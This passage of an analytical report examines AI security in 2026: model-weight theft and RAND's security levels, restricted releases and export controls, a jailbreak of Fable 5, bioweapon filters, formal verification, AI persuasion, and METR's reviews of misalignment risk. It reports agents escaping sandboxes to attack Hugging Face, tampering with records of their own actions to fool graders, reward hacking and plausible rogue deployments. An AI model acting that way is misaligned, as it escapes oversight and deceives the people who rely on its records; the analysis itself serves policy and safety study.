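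Companies responded quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer, the first time it had paused any AI development over safety. But OpenAI said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also found that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its written policy committed it to a pause at that level. The pause is therefore better evidence that companies act on rules set in advance than that they act out of embarrassment.

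The events of May and June also count against Gyges's diagnosis. People at OpenAI were paying attention. They saw the agents misbehave, and in June they correctly worked out what was going on. But they lacked a rule that obliged them to tell the right people and stop the run. Four quiet months are also limited evidence, since two of the organisations Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. And airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants all work under detailed laws, with inspectors who can fine them or shut them down.

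Competition is the main reason to want common rules. OpenAI says its security work has added significant cost and delay to its research. A rival that skips such work gains time, which gives the careful company a reason to do less of it too. Kapoor and Narayanan want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, partly to end their habit of moving fast and breaking things. A law covering every large developer would reduce the advantage of carelessness if the penalties were large enough. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

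Detailed rules could also do damage. If the 30-minute limit were law, it might be too slow for next year's agents or too strict for a harmless experiment. Britain has so far preferred to develop good practice first. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute isn't trying to impose requirements, but hopes that shared practice will later inform formal standards.

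SB 53 lies between the two approaches. Each developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise it for not following that framework. This leaves the technical details to people who understand the systems, but it also gives developers an incentive to make vague commitments. Unless OpenAI includes the 30-minute rule in its published framework, it could drop the rule without breaching its duty to follow the framework.

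## How does the argument deal with stolen models and human attackers?

The security framing should be strongest when the adversary is a person, because engineers developed access restrictions, encryption and monitoring to stop people. An attacker might steal a model or misuse one that a company sells. The company can cut off a customer who misuses its model, but it can't take back a stolen copy.

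### Why a stolen model has no safeguards

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the harmful ones. They keep logs, close the accounts of people who misuse the model, and can switch it off. All of these safeguards except the refusals run on the company's systems. A thief who copies the model's weights can run it elsewhere without those safeguards, and can remove the refusals with further training.

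*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, examines the theft of model weights. To use stolen weights, a thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights themselves. The thief also needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. By RAND's count, a leading model had already leaked irreversibly at least once, and perhaps twice.

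Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they are so large. If a company lets only one megabyte a second leave its servers, copying a terabyte of weights takes more than 11 days, which gives its staff time to notice. Some of the experts RAND consulted considered such limits very useful, but others thought the limits would fail and get in the way of legitimate work.

Know-how is harder to protect than model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that someone can pass on a valuable training method in a brief conversation. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic warns that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Guarding a model's weights therefore protects that model but can't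 stop others from building a similar one.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each based on the attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
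| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, least privilege, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
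| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use, eight layers |

Extra layers of security help a lot if they are independent. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through two is one in 100, and through four it is one in 10,000. But if someone forgets a copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine, an attacker can steal that copy without getting through any of the layers. RAND therefore warns that heavy spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for neglecting another.

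In 2024 RAND judged that SL5, its highest level, was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND left out measures that would need novel research, so the main obstacles were development time, cost and lost productivity. Its experts disagreed much more about the top levels than the bottom ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined superpower. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to turn SL5 into requirements for data centres.

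### What the companies have reached

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which cover both misuse and the theft of weights, into effect with Claude Opus 4. That same month, the company reduced the range of attackers that the theft protections had to stop. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) uses to match safeguards to a model's dangers, had exempted the protections from stopping only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revised version extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, objects that many outside attackers can hack an insider, so a company vulnerable to its insiders is also vulnerable to those attackers. RAND's reasoning supports this objection, since RAND treats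 protection against insiders as protection against outsiders who pose as them.

Anthropic's protections still excluded some attackers in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's own document, they are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic says no leading developer can currently stop such insiders or states. It lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access, but the public version of the document removes the caveats on six of them.

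Less is known about the other companies. According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Google DeepMind said it had implemented SL2, and it had no plans to go beyond SL4. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on SL4. Outsiders can't check that estimate because the companies don't publish enough detail.

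Anthropic's plans for the higher levels have become more conditional. Its earlier policy said a later standard would protect weights from states. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the 2026 version instead recommends SL4 for the whole industry, because a company that adopted it alone might fall behind its competitors. The change did not weaken any existing protection. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. But it thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027, so its models may become much more attractive to steal before it can protect them from states.

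Model theft is a difficulty for the claim that security is sufficient. It is a classic security problem, and experts largely know what a much stronger defence would look like. Companies still haven't built it, partly because each one fears paying for it alone.

### Restricted release

A company that keeps a model's weights private can decide who uses the model and for what. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the company offered the model only to a closed network of partners. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had anything comparable.

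In June, Anthropic released the next model in two versions with the same weights. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to trusted Glasswing partners for defensive work. The public got Fable 5, and Anthropic set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Government officials can test a model and its safeguards before either kind of release, and the company can then fix the problems they find before attackers have access.

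Restricted release depends on everyone who holds a key keeping it secure. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Glasswing launched. The commentary on Anthropic's risk report describes what may be the same breach, in which contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key and could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the weights. If they had taken the weights, they could have kept running the model after the key was cancelled.

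Fortune (2026) reported in April that some analysts dismissed these limited releases as marketing, although most agreed that AI had become dangerously good at hacking. They also pointed out that publicly available models could already carry out sophisticated attacks. Withholding a model therefore denies attackers only the capabilities they can't get elsewhere.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

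The American government tested that principle on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the two models it had released three days earlier. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

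The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious it was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. In its tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws as Fable 5, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

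Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but a coalition of cybersecurity experts made the same argument, according to CIO Dive. The tests are good evidence that the reported examples gave attackers little they didn't already have, but they don't show what the same technique might have gotten Fable 5 to do on a harder target. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so outsiders can't properly judge its reasoning. Other agencies did not review the order beforehand, and the official responsible told Congress that the law didn't require it, according to S&P Global (2026).

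On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and CyberScoop expects it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence.

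Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. OpenAI had meanwhile been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

To make such decisions less arbitrary, Anthropic and several partners are drafting a way to score jailbreaks. They propose to score each one by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The first criterion would have addressed the main dispute in June if someone other than the developer had assessed it.

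The episode shows that a government can cut off access to a model worldwide within hours, as long as the weights stay on one company's servers. But this power is imprecise when the company can't tell its users apart. An order aimed at foreigners also deprived American defenders of the model for up to 19 days.

### Attacks by people using AI

Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which human attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It concludes that AI has largely closed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored groups and individuals. It found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. Strong safeguards could explain this, but so could limited access, since Mythos was never open to the public and Fable was available for only about two months of that period. The company can also report only the misuse it detects.

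Researchers were already worried in April about the scale of AI-assisted attacks and how little skill they require. Fortune reported that AI was increasingly automating work that once took an expert, such as searching code for flaws and combining several exploits in one attack, so even a novice could target thousands of systems at once.

This is a good reason to spend on ordinary defences such as prompt software updates, multifactor login and separate backups. They work whichever model the attacker uses and whether or not its developer trained it to refuse. Neither source measures how many attacks they would have stopped. The evidence is weaker for restricting only the most advanced models, because the attackers in Anthropic's cases used models that were on general sale.

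Ordinary defences also work only where organisations maintain them. RAND cites the attack on LastPass, a password storage company, which began with a flaw in software whose maker had released a fix more than two years earlier. Automation gives attackers many more chances to find such a lapse, so even a small failure rate can lead to a breach, as it could with OpenAI's thousands of agents.

### Open-weight models

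Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. The best of these models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model once it is public. Users can remove its safeguards, just as a thief could with a stolen model, and nobody can withdraw it the way the American government withdrew Fable 5.

Restrictions therefore give defenders time. If an open model matches Mythos six months later, Glasswing's partners will have had six months to repair their software, and the restriction's value depends on how much they repaired. The delay may be shorter than developers expect. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. In August, the blog commenting on Anthropic's risk report said that GLM 5.3, a freely available model, was as capable as Mythos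 5, although it gave no test results.

To close this gap, the American government reportedly plans to extend its AI framework to open-weight models once they reach Mythos's level of hacking ability, according to Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race*. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* also mentions reports that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. A ban could keep law-abiding companies from using these models but would do little to stop criminals, who could download the files anyway.

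Supporters of open weights argue that closed models have their own dangers. Willison quotes a letter that warns that attackers can breach closed models and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. With open models, many more researchers can look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. This is a good argument for open models in general, but it doesn't justify releasing every model, because a safeguard developed after release won't reach the copies attackers already hold.

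Even a worldwide ban on open weights would leave states free to build their own models. In its position on open weights, Anthropic suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its military and intelligence agencies.

### Biological misuse

Helping someone make a biological weapon could do far more harm than helping a thief steal passwords, and a vaccine takes much longer to develop and deliver than most software fixes. AI companies therefore put some of their strongest filters on biology. These filters can fail for ordinary reasons. For about eleven months until April 2026, Anthropic's blocking filters for biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate its models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap affected roughly 50,000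 people.

The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had another model search the transcripts it had kept, and found no evidence of concerning misuse. Anthropic argues that serious help with a weapon would require repeated conversations over weeks, which is a reason to monitor patterns across many requests. It plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to allow this monitoring. Customers who pay for a service that keeps none of their data would lose some privacy.

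AI is also getting better at finding gaps in the filters. In 2026 Anthropic compared an automated testing system with outside experts who had competed for rewards by trying to get past its biological classifiers. The system did at least as well as the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days, while the contests had taken weeks or months. Developers can use such a system to fix gaps before release, but attackers may eventually have similar ones.

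Someone with dangerous instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so defenders can intervene at points that no AI company controls. Firms that make DNA to order can check requests against known dangerous pathogens and verify who is buying. Those checks work even if the buyer used a stolen model or no AI at all, but they have to be widespread, because a buyer refused by one firm can try another. If prevention fails, disease surveillance, vaccines and protective equipment can limit the harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor similarly makes resilience its main approach to catastrophic risk. Most of this work belongs to health agencies, laboratories and DNA suppliers, so people budgeting for AI security could easily overlook it.

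### Do guarded laboratories distract from insecure products?

Some security practitioners worry that "AI security" increasingly means preventing China from obtaining American models. They think this focuses on protecting the AI company and neglects the hospitals, banks and small firms that use its products. Even if no one steals a model's weights, an assistant built on that model can still obey instructions in a stranger's email. These practitioners also fear that governments will use national security to justify secrecy and special access, as they did when they sought ways around encryption in the 1990s.

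Past incidents partly support this criticism. Protecting Anthropic's weights would not have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database, and it does not stop prompt injection. But the theft of a very capable model could cause more harm than all the recorded deletions together, so counting past incidents is a poor way to divide money between protecting weights and restricting agents. The two jobs also fall largely to different people. An AI company's security team can isolate its weights while product teams and customers narrow their agents' permissions. The two jobs compete mainly for the attention of governments, which have so far intervened more forcefully over who may use the leading models than over how safely companies connect them to email, files and bank accounts.

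## Does the argument hold when the AI is more capable than its guards?

AI developers replace their agents with more capable ones every few months. A defence that holds against today's agents may therefore fail against more capable ones with the same motives, even if nobody weakens it. For this reason, many researchers who think AI companies should have used better controls in 2026 still worry about relying on controls.

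The objection assumes that agents will keep getting better at finding ways around controls and that their motives will stay much the same. It doesn't assume that agents are malicious or better than their guards at everything. An agent only has to find one gap that the guards have left open.

Controls lower the chance that any one attempt to get past a barrier succeeds, while alignment lowers the number of attempts. The chance of success rises with the agent's capability. If an agent never tries, its ability to get past the barrier doesn't matter, but nobody yet knows how to confirm that an agent will never try. Testing the barrier can't guarantee that it will hold either, because the results apply only to the agents tested.

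### Ajeya Cotra's version

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, thinks focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". Cotra says in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that a company can harden its sandboxes, but its agents will be much more capable in six months. If those agents have the same motives as the July agents, they will "try their hardest to find holes in your security".

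Cotra's argument depends as much on the agents' effort as on their skill. Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them and try to replace it. In July, hundreds of agents spent days on the problem, whereas six months earlier a typical publicly known case of reward hacking involved a single agent that edited its own tests or opened a file of answers.

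Wijk and colleagues also judged that the group of agents reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. A company that tests its sandbox against one agent at a time could therefore underestimate what the sandbox has to withstand. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. They wanted to fool the automated grader, but human investigators rely on the same records.

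One incident can't establish a trend, and the six-month figure is a forecast. But Cotra claims only that hardening the environment won't be enough by itself. The agents' second escape in early July, within hours of OpenAI's repairs, supports this.

Cotra wants AI companies, researchers and governments to develop a science of training models that aren't motivated to cheat, and minimum standards that apply to every company. That science barely exists. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to avoid relying on control alone than to rely on alignment alone.

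### Do the guards improve too?

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders get better tools too. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that giving defenders powerful AI often shifts the balance in their favour, because they can find and repair flaws in their own systems before an attack. They would judge the danger in each field by the balance between offence and defence, rather than only by what an attacker's AI can do.

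Some researchers who take misalignment seriously have long accepted that computer security may be unusual in that the defender can win even against a far more capable attacker. A program does only what its code and the machine allow. If it contains no flaw that an attacker can use, greater intelligence doesn't help, just as the best chess player can't give checkmate with a lone king. These researchers didn't think that defenders had reached this position, and they worried about other targets that are harder to secure. Staff are one such target, because a company can't prove the same things about people that it can prove about a program.

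The reply also assumes that the guards have AI as good as the attacker's and can trust it. Inside an AI company, the newest model may be the one under test, so the only equally capable guard is another copy of it, which may have the same motives. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on a model that had taken part in it. Cotra told Axios that they don't believe the model deceived them but have no way to confirm this. An older model might be more trustworthy, but it would be less able to follow what the new one was doing.

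The history of cyberattacks gives the defenders some support. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* notes that the cyber catastrophes people predicted around 2010 never came. Attacks have done serious damage, including more than $10 billion of economic harm from two attacks within six weeks in 2017, but most developed countries' official statistics attribute no deaths to them. The essay gives three reasons. First, people rarely let human safety depend entirely on computers. Second, only a few organisations can carry out the most destructive attacks, and most of them are states that weigh the consequences. Third, defenders can use the same tools as attackers, so neither side has gained a lasting advantage.

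Cheaper and better attack tools are already making fear of retaliation a weaker restraint, because they reach people who care less about it. This fear is also poor protection against a rogue agent. Most of OpenAI's agents knew Hugging Face was out of bounds and attacked it anyway.

Keeping human safety independent of computers protects people however clever the attacker is. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, thousands of passengers had their flights cancelled or diverted, but aircraft already in the air landed safely using backup communications and manual flying. The same backups would have been available if a hacker had caused the failure. This protection lasts only as long as people keep the backups and the skill to use them, and they could lose both by handing more of the work to AI agents.

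### One flaw among 200 components

Suppose an attacker can reach 200 components of an organisation's systems, such as servers, login pages and software libraries, and each has a 0.5% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can find and use. If the chances are independent, the probability that none of them does is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of finding at least one usable flaw.

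A more capable agent can recognise usable flaws that a weaker one would miss, so the 0.5% rises even if the software stays the same. Formal verification, which proves that code meets its specification, can lower the figure again.

| Situation | Components that may have a usable flaw | Chance for each | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker attacker | 200 | 0.1% | 18% |
| Starting case | 200 | 0.5% | 63% |
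| Stronger attacker | 200 | 1% | 87% |
| Proofs rule out all flaws in 100 components | 100 | 0.5% | 39% |
| Proofs rule out all flaws in 180 components | 20 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Proofs rule out all flaws in 198 components | 2 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Proofs rule out 70% of the flaws in every component | 200 | 0.15% | 26% |

Verifying half of the components helps less than one might expect, because the attacker can attack the other half. To get the risk down to 1%, the organisation has to verify all but two. Proofs still hold against a stronger attacker. If one arrives after the organisation has verified 180 components, those 180 are still safe, and the total risk rises from 10% to 18%. With no components verified, it would rise from 63% to 87%. These figures illustrate the older argument that defenders can win against a more capable attacker, but only where they have complete proofs.

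The last row is more realistic, because a proof usually rules out only one kind of flaw. The 70% is invented, but it shows that an organisation could verify everything it owns and still face a one-in-four chance of a usable flaw.

Real components aren't independent, because many use the same libraries, so flaws tend to come in clusters. That makes a breach somewhat less likely than the formula suggests, but more damaging. An attacker also often needs several flaws in a row. If the organisation has two independent layers, each with 200 components like those in the starting case, the chance of getting through both is about 40%. If 180 of the 200 components in each layer are verified, the chance falls below 1%, so combining proofs and layers works much better than using either alone.

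### Flaws found and flaws fixed in 2026

By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded for the year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the security company VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

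Most of these flaws were probably in the software already, so finding them is progress if somebody then fixes them. Large companies can fix flaws quickly. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume.

Elsewhere, repairs have fallen far behind discovery. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that AI has found, many of them through Project Glasswing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 that had been reported to the software's maintainers. Some of the reports may have been too recent at the time of the count for anyone to have acted on them, but the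 figure shows why better tools for finding flaws don't automatically favour the defender. If the organisation with 200 components used AI to find 90% of its flaws and fixed them all, its risk would fall from 63% to about 10%. If it fixed only 4% of those it found, its risk would still be about 62%.

The PHP emergency in October tested the whole process on a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers auditing PHP with OpenAI and Google models discovered two critical flaws, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners installed the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access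 to their own sites.

By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). On that evidence, the defenders did better than the attackers. They found the flaws first and made a fix available to every website. But they also needed some of the world's best-known websites to restrict access while they caught up, and they could not rely on such restrictions often.

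Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September. It told CyberScoop that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This supports the practitioners' view of the present. It doesn't address Cotra's worry about next year's frontier agents, because the attackers were people using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to stronger ones.

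### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Proofs could eliminate some flaws, but until recently they took too much work for most software. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes it as about 8,700 lines of code with a machine-checked proof that it does exactly what its specification requires for every input. Verifying it took 20 person-years.

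In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that standard defences are no longer sufficient now that AI can easily find and exploit bugs. The project started from each library's existing fuzz tests, which try many odd inputs but can't try them all. Software turned each test into a formal specification, and Claude had to prove that the test program would never crash from a memory error, whatever the input. A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs, so accepting them doesn't require trusting Claude.

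The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat. In a buffer overflow, a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it, which an attacker can sometimes use to take over the program.

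The guarantee holds only for inputs of up to 64 megabytes, code compiled for RISC-V (a type of chip that most servers don't use), and test programs that do one thing at a time. It covers only the parts of a library that the test program calls, in the way the test program calls them, so a different program could use the same library in a way that the proof doesn't cover.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that does formal verification, describe two more general ways a valid proof can mislead. The proof may be about a simplified model that doesn't match the real program. In one benchmark, specifications written by leading AI models scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on whether they matched the code they were meant to describe. The proof may also establish something other than what people wanted to know. One AI system had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ is 5, then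 3ˣ⁺² is 51 (the correct answer is 45). It defined x as a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition could never hold and the false claim became provable.

Anthropic's project largely avoids the first problem, because the proofs are about the compiled code that the chip runs. It limits the second by proving something simple. "This program never crashes from a memory error" is much harder to misunderstand than "this program handles payments correctly". But as people ask for more ambitious proofs, they will depend more on whoever writes the specification. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for getting a proof accepted has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. Doing so would be reward hacking, so a company that lets an agent write both the specification and the proof needs a well-aligned agent or a careful human reviewer.

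Memory errors are also only one kind of flaw. Another is the logic bug, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. For example, a bank's website might show customers someone else's statement when they change a number in the web address. A proof that the site can't crash would still hold, because this bug doesn't crash it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Its researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

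Many of the failures in 2026 involved neither kind of bug. The access tokens that agents used at PocketOS and Hugging Face were valid, so even a server proven to accept only valid tokens would have accepted them.

### Can AI outguess or outtalk its guards?

People approve actions, answer alarms and hold keys, so an AI that could reliably predict or persuade them could get past many technical controls. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that control would be much easier if fears of superhuman persuasion proved unfounded. They made two testable predictions: that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and that it would not do so at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

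Both predictions come from Narayanan and Kapoor's view that chance partly decides the outcome of many tasks, which limits how well anyone can do, and that trained people are already close to that limit. Chess is different because faster and deeper calculation keeps improving play. Bensinger and colleagues expect most tasks to be more like games. In Go, AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

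The forecasting prediction hasn't been refuted so far, but recent results come close. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). That result doesn't refute the prediction, because the contest was open to anyone and didn't compare AI with a trained team. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more relevant test, also run by Metaculus. On questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. These questions weren't confined to geopolitics, so this still isn't quite the test that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed.

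The professionals had led by 20 points a year before the spring round. Someone who expects AI to overtake people will conclude that it is catching up quickly and about to pass them. But Narayanan and Kapoor's theory also allows AI to catch up quickly and then tie with people, if both have reached the limit. The gap was similarly small in spring and summer, which fits a limit slightly better, but two rounds are too few to tell. If the bots take a clear lead over the next year, that will be strong evidence against the theory.

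The persuasion results are worse for the guards. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar test, in which an AI tried to get people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. By that standard, the new result doesn't refute their prediction, since a donor may be glad to have given. A fairer test would measure whether AI can get people to do something they would plainly regret, such as handing over a password. In the British government's test, the software maintainer refused when an agent pressed them to approve malicious code, but that was one attempt on one person.

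The result does weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. If canvassers were already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, an AI could not have raised nearly three times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that it is harder to persuade people to act against their own interests than to give away spare change. That may be true, but they would need a different argument for it.

Even so, persuasion has limits. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot covertly argue against people's views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The larger effect may be more useful to someone guarding an AI, because a guard who has a long conversation with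 a persuasive agent takes a risk that a guard who only reads its logs may largely avoid. A company can reduce that risk by requiring a second person who hasn't spoken to the agent to approve anything irreversible.

### Why METR judged the risk at Anthropic to be low

A safety argument can depend heavily on a model's limitations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its first claim is that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. The weaknesses Anthropic lists in this argument include that the models might be better at this than it believes, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as it trains larger ones. Anthropic had already raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low"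 to "low" since the previous report, according to the commentary in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

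The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. The judgement also covers only one company at one time. Still, it is awkward for both camps, because METR's main reason for thinking that people were safe was neither controls, which Narayanan and Kapoor would like to rely on, nor the models' goals, which alignment researchers would like to rely on.

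Reassurances about AI risk had for some time relied partly on the models' limited capability, including in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). By early 2026, those limits offered less reassurance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. It also noted that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, in tasks that would take people weeks.

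Models seem to be overcoming their limits faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

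*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that measurement is becoming harder at the same time. A company that relies on its models' limits needs to know when those limits no longer hold, and needs stronger safeguards or better-aligned models in place before then. In October, METR was not confident that the methods behind the "low" rating would have detected a higher risk.

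## Which catastrophic scenarios does the argument explain, and which does it leave out?

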